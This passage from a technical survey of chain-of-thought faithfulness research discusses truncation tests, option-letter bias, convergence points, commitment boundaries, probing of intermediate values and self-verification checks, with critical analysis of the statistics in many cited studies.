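A bias as strong as 70% is extreme. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose the last of four options for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as it should have. If guesses and final answers were both spread across the four letters as that system's answers were, they would match by chance 30% of the time, and a same-answer rate of 70% would mean that the model had already settled on its answer in 57% of cases. Reasoning does not reliably remove such a preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the estimated position bias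 of three small models grew when they reasoned before choosing, and in a fourth it reversed, which would make chance matches rarer.

Correcting for chance also matters when researchers check the truncation test against human judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* compared the test's results with its own labels on algebra problems. For one model the two agreed in 89.0% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, was −5.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The highest kappa among the four models was 33.7.

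### Option bias and accuracy in older models

The letter preference that Bentham and colleagues found in small models could be extreme. The smallest Pythia model they tested gave the same answer with and without reasoning on all 500 questions from ARC (Easy), and was right on 22.8% of them. On TruthfulQA it scored 100% without reasoning, because the original file always lists the correct answer as A.

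In addition to the normalised rate, they tried a more direct correction. They put the options in one order for the answer without reasoning and in another for the answer with reasoning, and then compared the content of the chosen options. On ARC (Challenge), the results were:

| Model | Same-answer rate, same order (%) | Same-answer rate, different orders (%) | Accuracy with reasoning, different orders (%) |
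|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 99.8 | 23.0 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.1 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.6 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 |

The smallest model's rate fell to chance, while the largest model's hardly changed. The corrected rate is close to accuracy in every row. Across all their models and benchmarks, a straight-line fit to accuracy accounted for 86.2% of the variation in the corrected rate, compared with 74% for the normalised rate. With letter preference removed, most of the remaining matches are probably questions that the model gets right both times. Bentham and colleagues warn that this version changes both the order and the reasoning, so some of the drop for Llama 2 7B may come from sensitivity to the order alone.

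These models are old and weak, but the problem persists wherever a task is too hard for the model. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, out of their comparison of model sizes because the smaller models' answers were concentrated on particular choices.

The link with accuracy also appears in individual chains. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used 633 chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed from one cut to the next. They changed more in the unfaithful chains, the opposite of what we would expect if a stable forced answer were a sign of unfaithful reasoning. When less change was taken as a sign of unfaithfulness, the measure ranked a random unfaithful chain as less faithful than a random faithful one only 37% of the time,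 compared with 50% by chance. Ranking chains by whether the final answer was wrong gave about 70%, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. The measure of change also did worse than chance among chains with correct answers. Human labels are not direct evidence of a model's internal process, but these labels don't support treating a stable answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

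### Checks that make a forced answer credible

Asking for the forced answer in two wordings helps with two errors in the same-answer rate. The rate is too low when a prompt draws out a placeholder although the model has settled on an answer, and too high when a guess happens to match the final answer. Counting only chains where both answers match the final one excludes many lucky guesses, while counting chains where at least one matches includes conclusions that a single wording missed. If the model has settled in 60% of chains and guesses among four options in the rest, a single wording gives a rate of 70%. Requiring both answers to match would lower this to 62.5% if the guesses were independent, because both would match only one time in 16. Guesses from the same prefix are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Mo and colleagues propose requiring two wordings to agree but did not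 test the idea. Activation probes need no wording because they read the answer from the model's internal state, but *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes a readable answer from a decision.

If a model favours one letter, its two answers will match more often, and shuffling the options between them exposes this. Shuffling is easy at cut 0, but at later cuts the prefix may already say "so B is wrong", and the experimenter must change the letters in the text to fit the new order. Some answers will still match by chance, so the same-answer rate still needs the correction for chance. A model may also still recognise options from their wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested for this with legal questions by placing the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignored what the options said, its four accuracies would add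 up to 100%, so a higher total means that it was using their content.

The same-answer rate partway through the chain needs to be compared with a baseline, the rate at cut 0, where the model answers before any reasoning. If the rate is 68% at cut 0 and 70% halfway through, the first half of the reasoning added only two points, and most of the matches come from knowledge, guesses or cues in the options. Without the baseline, an experimenter may credit the early steps with answers that were available before them. The baseline must itself be free of reasoning. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) describes models working through their reasoning steps in the answer when the reasoning section is closed to them. Such a leak raises the baseline and makes the written reasoning look less necessary than it was.

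A cap on answer length prevents the model from continuing to reason after the cut. Continued reasoning raises the same-answer rate wherever it occurs, most of all at early cuts. But a cap that is too tight lowers the rate by cutting off long answers, so the right limit depends on the answer format. Koh and colleagues, who needed intermediate answers to decide where to stop reasoning, allowed 2 tokens for an option letter and 30 for the longer mathematical expressions in MATH.

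When the model barely prefers one answer, counting that answer as settled raises the same-answer rate. Recording the answer probabilities prevents this. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracks the probability of the final answer after each step. *STEP* (2026) does the same using a single pass through the model per step. The pass generates no text, so it leaves no room for further reasoning.

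Some evidence suggests that confidence is a better guide than agreement to whether a model has finished. Mo and colleagues compared the two as stopping rules at the same positions in the same chains. Among rules that saved at least 20% of the tokens, the best agreement rule lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the best confidence rule lowered it by 3.1.

Confidence can still mislead if the experimenter considers only the option letters. Suppose the model gives D a probability of 0.003 and the other three letters 0.001 between them, because "Wait" is a much more likely continuation. If the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, D appears to have a probability of 75%. Their total before rescaling, 0.004, would have shown that the model was not ready to answer.

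## Early convergence: the first part of the reasoning settles the answer

If a forced answer passes these checks halfway through a chain and never changes afterwards, the first half was enough for the model to reach its answer. Whether the model needed that half depends on the forced answer at cut 0. If that answer was already the same, the whole chain may be post-hoc. If it was different, something in the first half changed the answer.

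The AOC can hide this difference, as the earlier example with four-sentence chains showed. The average convergence point can hide it too. Suppose we have two sets of questions, all with long chains of equal length. In the first, the split set, half of the answers are settled before the reasoning starts and the other half settle only at the last step. In the second, the midway set, every answer settles exactly halfway through the chain.

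| | Split set | Midway set |
|---|---|---|
| Same-answer rate at cut 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Same-answer rate three quarters of the way through | 50% | 100% |
| AOC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average convergence point | 50% | 50% |
| Average share of the text after it | 50% | 50% |

The curve for the split set stays at 50% until the end, so the area above it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The curve for the midway set is at 0% for half of the chain and then at 100%, so the area above it is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same-answer rate at cut 0 again distinguishes the sets, as does the full distribution of convergence points.

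### Where answers settle

Liu and Wang published such distributions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on five benchmarks. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, the convergence ratio was most often near 0, so the model often needed almost no written reasoning to reach its final answer. It often settled much later on the other benchmarks, with peaks around 0.8 for GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems) and near 0.9 for GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. According to the abstract, models typically converge after 60% of the steps on mathematics. If that figure is an average, it is compatible with a peak at 0.8, because a minority of chains that settle very early would pull the average down.

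Datta and colleagues counted the chains whose forced answer never changed, from cut 0 to the end, separately from the rest. Their results for the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B were:

| Task | Forced answer never changed | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Four-option questions | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% |
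| Numeric answers | 19.4% | 42.6% |

The last column seems to cover only chains whose answer changed at least once. If it also included chains whose answer never changed, and counted all of their text as coming after the decision, the share for tool choice would be close to 100%. Tool choice and numeric answers have almost the same share in that column, although the model nearly always had its final tool choice from the start and usually changed its number along the way.

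The paper reports as its main results that answers changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. The 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since the unsmoothed share ranges from 2% for tool choice to 81% for numeric answers. The 760 matches the plain average of the four tasks after smoothing, which ignores brief flips; without smoothing, the average is about 550. The smoothed value for tool choice comes from only about a dozen chains, because the answer changed in just 1.2% of 1,000.

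Datta and colleagues also tested early stopping. On numeric questions, removing all of the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 60 points, but removing only the end of it did much less harm. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its current answer would be its final one, and stopped the reasoning when the probe was confident enough. At one setting, this removed 41% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, which is probably two questions in a test set of 78. On four-option questions about tool choice, removing all of the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 15 points. The paper's title, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, therefore fits tool choice much better than arithmetic. The experiments did not examine whether the later text explains anything.

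On harder benchmarks, the forced answer never changed in 39% of chains for Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), 36% for GPQA-Diamond and 27% for AIME 2026. In chains where it did change, 50%, 46% and 16% of the tokens, respectively, came after the last change. The low figure for AIME agrees with the late peak that Liu and Wang found on an earlier edition. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was 5.2%, so at least 86% of the answers that never changed were wrong. Some of them may have been guesses or placeholders that the model never replaced.

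### How the definition changes the figure

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, report that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the model "has already reached its final answer". The range covers five models, each tested on five benchmarks. They count from the first point where the model's answer matches its final one. The answer may still change after that point, so their range is an upper limit on the share of tokens that come after the answer has settled for good.

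Answers in these chains changed a good deal. When three forced answers in a row first agreed, they were wrong 64% of the time on average. In 55% of those wrong cases, the full reasoning reached the correct answer. Some of the text after an apparently stable answer was therefore needed to correct it.

A stricter definition does not always reduce the share of reasoning that comes after the answer settles. *Concise-9B* (2026) finds that 65–67% of the reasoning comes after the convergence point in chains that end correctly, and 59% in chains that end wrongly. The models often settled on a wrong answer early too, then kept checking it without changing it.

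In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead use the content of the text to define a "reasoning completion point", the end of the first complete solution. They located it with a language model and confirmed it by hand. When they stopped the reasoning somewhat before this point, the models often still answered correctly but wrote a longer final answer that made up for the missing steps, much like the models that kept reasoning after an inserted end marker. On AIME 2024, the completion point varied widely between problems and between the two models tested, with no clear pattern.

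The table compares these measurements with those of Scalena and colleagues, who looked for the largest rise in confidence.

| Work | When an answer counts as settled | Share of the reasoning after that point |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | last change of answer | most often about 20% of sentences on GSM8K and MATH-500, about 10% on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024 |
| Datta and colleagues | last change of answer, in chains with at least one change | 36% of tokens on four-option questions, 43% on numeric ones (Qwen3-4B) |
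| *Concise-9B* | last change of answer | 65–67% if the final answer is right, 59% if it is wrong |
| Min and colleagues | first match with the final answer | 41–52% of tokens |
| Scalena and colleagues | largest rise in confidence, in chains where reasoning helped | 77–87% of tokens for a Gemma model, 32–57% for gpt-oss-20b |

The rows use different models, benchmarks and definitions, so they can't be ranked against one another. The shares also don't measure how many of the answers the model could have given at the start.

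### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues studied three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, a model from Google. They used four benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They forced an answer after every sentence and defined the commitment boundary i\* as follows:

Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1)

i\* = the sentence i with the largest Δ(i)

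Here p(i) is the model's confidence after the first i sentences, taken from the first token of the forced answer. Different answers can begin with the same token, as 49 and 420 both begin with the token 4 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers discarded chains where this happened, which were about 9% of chains on average but 57% for Gemma on AIME.

In gpt-oss-20b, confidence was mostly near either its level without reasoning or its final level. Across 3,119 of this model's chains on MATH-500, the largest jump was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). The evidence for a single decisive sentence is therefore strongest for one model on one benchmark. Before the boundary, Gemma and Qwen3-14B more often had high confidence in answers they later dropped.

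Gemma often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In every chain analysed, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full chain. This supports the claim that the answer had stabilised, though confidence could still have changed considerably while staying above the midpoint.

Agents that choose a series of actions seem to settle less abruptly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked the preferred action through the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions. The preference changed 6.0 times on average before it settled. The chance of a change by the next truncation point fell gradually, from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they warn that agents may not have a commitment boundary.

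How they selected their chains matters more for the question of post-hoc reasoning. They left out every chain in which the model was already right at cut 0, so their results don't show how common such chains are. In the chains they kept, the model may still have held the answer internally at cut 0 without giving it. Probes that read activations before the reasoning starts could test for this.

The same selection strengthens the case for early convergence, because every chain in the sample took the model from a wrong or missing answer to much greater confidence in the right one. If Gemma's boundary comes after 13% of the tokens, those tokens produced most of that change, and the remaining 87% did not alter the answer.

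The selection may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of difficulty. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary depends more on the model family than on the task, whereas Liu and Wang found that convergence came much later on harder tasks. Scalena and colleagues' sample would have excluded many of the easy questions that a model can answer without reasoning, which would make the benchmarks look more alike.

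The forced answers before the boundary suggest that the model was doing a calculation in the prefix. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b often gave other answers first, with an average probability of 0.69. Chains with at least one such intermediate answer were more than twice as long as chains without (688 tokens against 306). The intermediate answers in two chains for the same question were largely the same, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. These answers may have been hypotheses that the model considered and rejected, or partial results that it repeated when made to answer. In one of Gemma's chains, for instance, the forced answer was 21 partway through calculating 21 + 56 − 7 = 70.

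### Corrupting the numbers before and after the boundary

To check that the two sides of the boundary differ, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025. They picked a fixed percentage of the number tokens at random, raised or lowered each by 1 to 5, and forced the model to answer again. In one condition, they cut the chain at the boundary and altered numbers in the remaining prefix. In the other, they kept the full chain and altered numbers only after the boundary. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the answer stayed the same.

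| Numbers altered | Corrupted prefix, no tail | Intact prefix, corrupted tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

With its numbers unaltered, the prefix alone reproduced the original answer in every retained chain. Small changes to the numbers overturned 39% of the answers, so the content of the prefix mattered, not just the extra tokens in which the model could compute.

"Redundant" describes the text after the boundary better than "epiphenomenal", the term Scalena and colleagues use. The tail is redundant because the experimenter can delete it without changing the answer. But an epiphenomenon accompanies a process without affecting it, and the tail can affect the answer. Corrupting half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, even though the model still had the whole intact prefix, so the model was evidently reading the tail.

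The corrupted tail could have done this in at least two ways. Long chains often restate the answer near the end, so the model may have copied an altered number. Or errors in a recheck may have counted as evidence against the earlier result. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves open whether the original tail was a real check or had no effect on the answer.

The gap between the two columns also overstates how much more the prefix matters. A model with a corrupted prefix and no tail has no correct version of the calculation to use, while a model with a corrupted tail still has the intact prefix. A fairer comparison would keep the full text in both conditions and corrupt the same number of tokens, in the prefix in one condition and in the tail in the other. If the answer then stayed the same in 90% of runs with a corrupted prefix and an intact tail, the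 tail would have been able to replace much of the damaged prefix, and the two parts would look like partial copies of the same calculation.

The researchers are cautious about the term. They measured how the tail affects a forced final answer, and they note that the tail may serve other purposes, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping it answer follow-up questions.

### Sub-answers computed during the reasoning

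Truncation shows when an answer becomes available, but not whether the model computed it the way the text describes. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) looks inside models as they solve small arithmetic problems. In one, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. After seeing three worked examples, it copies the two equations, writes B = 5, substitutes to get A = 1 + 5, and ends with A = 6.

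The researchers trained probes to read each variable's value from the model's activations, with a separate probe for each combination of text position and layer. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. They counted a value as computed at the first position where a probe was right more than 90% of the time.

In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy reached this level for B in the equation B = 5 and for A in the equation A = 6. Before the reasoning began, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A 17.9%. On problems with three calculations, the values became readable one after another, each in the equation that stated it. The probes' accuracy typically rose a few tokens before the number appeared. A variable the model did not need for the answer never became reliably readable.

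The pattern held for nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. None of the probes for A exceeded 26% accuracy before the reasoning began. The probes for five models scored exactly 17.8%, which suggests that they did no better than always predicting the most common digit.

Probes may read a value that plays no part in the answer, so Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of the activations with those from a different problem. The model often gave the other problem's answer when they did this in the reasoning, but replacing activations in the problem statement had little effect. The final answer depended most on the latest equations that contained the values it needed. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the activations for B = 2 + 3 in the problem statement hardly affected the later B = 5, even though probes could partly read B there. The model computed B while writing it out, whether or not it had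 already done so earlier.

This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a changed forced answer, because the internal values appear in the same order and at about the same place as the values in the text. The setting was narrow, though. The models solved almost every problem, the worked examples fixed the format, and the chains contained no rechecking. The problems were also chosen to require several steps, while a factual question may need none. A linear probe can miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form, so low probe accuracy before the reasoning does not prove that the answer was absent.

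### A used prefix before a redundant tail

Suppose the model in this arithmetic example had continued after A = 6 with "Check: 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6, so A is 6." Cutting off the check would leave the answer at 6, so by the truncation argument the check would be post-hoc. But the model would still have computed B and then A in the equations before it. A chain of thought can therefore end in redundant text even when the model used the earlier steps and reported them faithfully. Making the check ten times longer would make more of the chain redundant, but the earlier equations would be no less faithful.

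Real chains are harder to verify, but there is some evidence that shortened ones still support their answers. Liu and Wang trained a classifier to stop the reasoning early. They then read the shortened chains for GPQA questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In 63.6% of these chains, the model reached the right answer but kept reasoning longer than necessary, and in 18.2% it stopped at the right moment. In 3%, it gave the right answer without reasoning that supported it. The percentages fit a sample of 33 chains, so 3% would be a single chain. Liu and Wang call reasoning faithful if it logically supports the answer, which is a weaker condition than describing how the model produced it. Most of the chains stopped after the convergence point, so the check does not show that the text up to that point would have been enough.

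Early convergence can also be harmful. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers by the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of the errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning. The correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, but the wrong one took the lead within the first quarter and kept it, so the opening text influenced the answer for the worse. Someone looking for the cause of the error would need to read that first quarter, and would wrongly dismiss it if they labeled the whole chain "post-hoc".

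A prefix can move the model to its final answer and still be unfaithful, because it can leave out part of the reason for that answer. For example, the model may also have relied on a hint in the question that it never mentioned.

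## Confirmatory exploration: checks that leave the answer unchanged

Premise 3 of the truncation argument is that text is post-hoc if it made no difference to the answer. Deleting the text from one chain shows what it did in that chain, but not what it would have done if the model had been wrong.

Suppose a model works out that 17 × 24 = 408 and then writes "Check: 17 × 25 = 425, and 425 − 17 = 408." Without the check, the answer is still 408. The text would be the same whether the check can catch errors, is biased towards the first answer, or has no effect on the final answer. These cases would differ if the model had first written 418. A working check would expose the error. A biased check would probably let 418 through, for instance because the model made a subtraction error that gave the result it expected. If the check had no effect, the model would answer 418 whatever the check came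 to.

### A useful check that rarely changes the answer

A hypothetical model's first answer is right 95% of the time, and it then runs a check that corrects 60% of wrong answers and never changes a right one. Out of 1,000 chains, 950 start with the right answer and keep it. Of the other 50, the check corrects 30 and leaves 20 unchanged. The answer stays the same in 97% of chains, but the check raises accuracy from 95% to 98% and cuts errors by more than half.

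The table compares this check with a biased one that corrects only 10% of wrong answers, and with inert text.

| | Working check | Biased check | Inert text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains with an unchanged answer | 97% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 98% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Share of unchanged answers that are right | 97.9% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Planted wrong answers that the model revises | 60% | 10% | 0% |

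A truncation test that cuts each chain just before the check has to distinguish 97% unchanged answers from 100%. In a sample of 100 chains, it would find no changed answers about 5% of the time, even though the check works. The cases differ far more in the last row, where an experimenter replaces the first answer with a wrong one and the check is assumed to catch planted errors as often as the model's own.

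Real checks also spoil some right answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the exact accounting:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × γ

Here p is the share of answers that were right before the check, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and γ is the share of right answers it spoils. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.6, the gain disappears once the check spoils about 3.2% of right answers. If it spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers, even a check that corrects every error lowers accuracy. A model that is usually right should therefore rarely change its answers, and we would expect a good checker to have a high same-answer rate.

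Net accuracy doesn't show how many answers a model changed. Reitich cites an older result in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right, then 183 after reviewing its own answers. It may have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17.

### First and final answers in reasoning models

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models revise an answer they have already written down. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to mark every line that stated a candidate answer, and called the text between two successive candidates a reflection. They classed a reflection as confirmatory if both answers were right or the same wrong answer appeared twice, and as corrective if a right answer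 replaced a wrong one.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% is a share of reflections, and most chains contain several, so these numbers are a weaker case against reflection than they appear. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated 6.3 candidate answers per chain, or more than five reflections. If 1% of them were corrective, up to 5% of chains would contain a correction. Most reflections also had nothing to correct, because the first answer was already right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that disappeared. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the last column below divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong.

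| Benchmark | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 67% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.4 | 82.6 | 19% |
| AIME 2024 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 3% |
| AMC | 96.4 | 95.8 | −17% |

The MATH-500 row is close to the invented example. The result in the AMC row comes from a difference of two chains out of 332. In all eight models, reflection after the first answer removed 29–67% of the errors on MATH-500 but at most 9% on AIME 2024, the harder benchmark.

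Part of the contrast may come from the measurement. People reviewed 426 of the marked candidates and accepted 94%. An error rate of 6% matters when only 4.8% of first answers are wrong. If the marking model labeled an intermediate value as an answer, the right answer that followed would look like a correction. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while MATH-500 also asks for expressions, so this error is probably more common there.

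Kang and colleagues also deleted the reflections. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one it found. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, even though the deleted text almost always confirms the answer. On MATH-500, the error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector sometimes seems to have stopped the model too soon, since accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by 4.2 points although the first and final answers there had differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points.

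Counting checks only from the first candidate answer misses all the earlier ones. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the role of each step in 1,260 chains on mathematics, science and argumentation. Reasoning models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per chain and the final answer 6.1 times. Of the steps that models explicitly corrected, 64% were logically sound originally, compared with 84% of their replacements. The models' comments on their own steps were also somewhat informative. On mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps they approved were right, compared with 66.2% of those they were unsure about and 45.6% of those they rejected.

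An answer can also stay unchanged after a check finds an error. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work through a command line checked their results in 99.5% of cases. Many wrong results passed the check, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which covers older models, also finds that detection and correction are largely separate abilities. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. The most accurate model, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. The errors that a strong model still makes may be the hardest to fix. Its answers would then stay unchanged because few are wrong and it has trouble repairing those that are.

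### Learning from chains that contain reflections

Kang and colleagues investigated why models improve when they train on chains full of reflections, even though reflections rarely correct anything. They took chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens and fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each one.

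Models trained on chains with six candidate answers scored an average of 4.05 points higher than models trained on chains with one, although their training set contained only about half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and the reflections that followed accounted for 0.3. The researchers suggest that chains with more reflections expose the model to more ways of approaching a problem. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points but the contribution of reflections by only 0.1 and 0.3.

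So a reflection can be useful as training material without affecting the answer in the chain where it appears. The training gains are not evidence for or against the checks having an effect within that chain.

In a second training experiment, the researchers used about 6,000 problems, each with one chain in which a wrong answer became right and another in which every candidate was right. They varied the share of problems represented by the corrective chain from 0 to 100%. This had no clear effect on how often the fine-tuned models replaced a wrong candidate with a right one. The checks in these small models did so with a probability of between 3.6% and 5.9% per reflection, far below the 60% in the invented example.

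Training models to check their own solutions appears to work better than showing them corrected chains. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained explicitly to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and also better at catching errors in the middle of their reasoning. So two models can write the same "let me check this" even though only one of them is likely to notice a mistake.

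### Checks that favour the first answer

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured the probability that Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B gave each option before any reasoning, and called a belief strong if most of the probability was on one option. In the main analysis, of Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, strong beliefs usually stayed the same after the reasoning, even when they were wrong. When the belief was strong, the reasoning was also shorter, with more of the text explaining the preferred option and less ruling out the others.

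*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also reports a test of how much reasoning text can change a model's answer. One model read another model's reasoning, which supported a different answer from the reader's initial choice. Across two benchmarks and both pairings of Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, the reader adopted the answer the text supported in 38–51% of cases when its own belief was strong, and in 57–83% when it was weak.

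The models changed even strongly held answers in more than a third of cases, so the reasoning text did have an effect. Keeping an answer can also be reasonable. If a model's confident answers are nearly always right, it should need good evidence before it drops one, as the formula above implies. Here, though, the content of the reasoning suggests bias, because a chain that mostly collects support for the preferred option is unlikely to find a reason against it. The evidence comes from small models that wrote one short chain per multiple-choice question, without the rechecking typical of current reasoning models.

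A check can also be biased because it is incomplete. *When Verification Fails* (2026) hypothesizes that models test only the most noticeable conditions and accept a claim that meets them. Asked for a two-digit prime whose digits add up to 10, such a model might confirm that 5 + 5 = 10 and accept 55 without testing whether it is prime. Adding the digits is a real check that could have rejected 56, but it cannot detect that 55 is not prime.

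### The evidence for inert steps

The most detailed evidence that late reasoning text has no effect comes from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into next-token probabilities, to measure the probability of the correct answer at each step of a chain. They counted the model as committed when this probability was above 0.3, and checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

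The researchers then sorted the mismatches. In 58.0% of 168,302 detections, the probability had moved by less than 0.02 since the previous step. They call these "confabulated steps", and describe them as text that continues after the model has committed. "Flat steps" is a more neutral name. Three results support their reading:

- In 314 chains with 1,704 flat steps, the model's internal answer never changed during a flat step, and in 90.1% of those steps the probability moved by less than 0.001.
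- When the researchers cut a chain at a flat step and forced an answer, it was right more often than after a cut at a random step, by 7.8 points.
- In 1,733 chains, they replaced a flat step with a flat step of the same length from an unrelated chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same replacement at a neighbouring or a random step cost about 2 points.

The researchers argue that if flat steps were genuine checks, at least some of the 314 chains should have contained a revision. But the absence of revisions is almost entirely a result of how they selected the steps. They chose steps where the probability barely moved, and a check that overturned the answer would have moved it by far more than 0.02, which would have put the step in another of their categories.

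The signal also misses much of what a check might do, because it tracks only the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and a model moves from 15 to 18 after a long recheck. The probability of 12 stays near zero throughout, so the signal barely changes even though the model's answer did.

A flat step also doesn't have to come after a commitment. By the researchers' definition, a mismatch also occurs when the text has already mentioned the correct answer but its internal probability is still below 0.3. They report that 85.4% of flat steps occurred in chains where the model had not locked onto the answer at least two steps before stating it. They take this as evidence that flat steps are separate from early commitment, but it fits poorly with the description of flat steps as text written after an early decision. In the 314 chains, the probability averaged a high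 0.851, but those chains contain fewer than 2% of all flat steps.

The truncation result has a similar problem. Among the flat steps in a chain, the researchers cut at the one where the correct answer had its highest probability. A forced answer there should be right more often than one at a random point, whatever effect the later text has. Cutting there beat cutting one or two steps away by only 2.8 points, and it had no advantage on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

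Replacing the text is a better test because it changes what the model reads. The researchers conclude that the model actively ignores flat steps. The average effect is near zero, which fits that conclusion, but this is partly because opposite effects cancel out. The replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects. A model that ignored the text would show neither effect. Replacing a check that had passed could also have no effect, since the calculation it confirmed would still be in the chain.

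*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also reports contrary evidence. The researchers added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished chains and let the models continue, on 40 questions per benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. The largest gains call for caution because some started from scores far below chance. Llama, for example, rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%. The first pass had probably often failed to produce a usable answer. The drop on PrOntoQA is harder to dismiss, and it shows that verification text from these models can change answers, including correct ones.

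Some flat steps are probably inert. In one example, a chain retraces a path through a graph for more than 30 steps after the probability of the correct answer has passed 0.8. But the experiments select steps where nothing happened, so they can't be used to estimate what share of those steps would have failed to reveal a mistake.

### Selection in hindsight

A smoke alarm stays silent on nights without a fire. Someone who studied only the silent nights would find that removing the battery made no difference. They would be wrong to conclude that the alarm is useless, because they chose those nights in hindsight by their outcome and then treated that outcome as a discovery.

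The convergence point builds this selection into many of the figures for early convergence, because by definition the forced answer never changes after it. Even a chain whose every step could have overturned the answer has a last change, and usually some text after it. Suppose a chain has 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others. The average number of steps after the last change is

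0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰ ≈ 7.9

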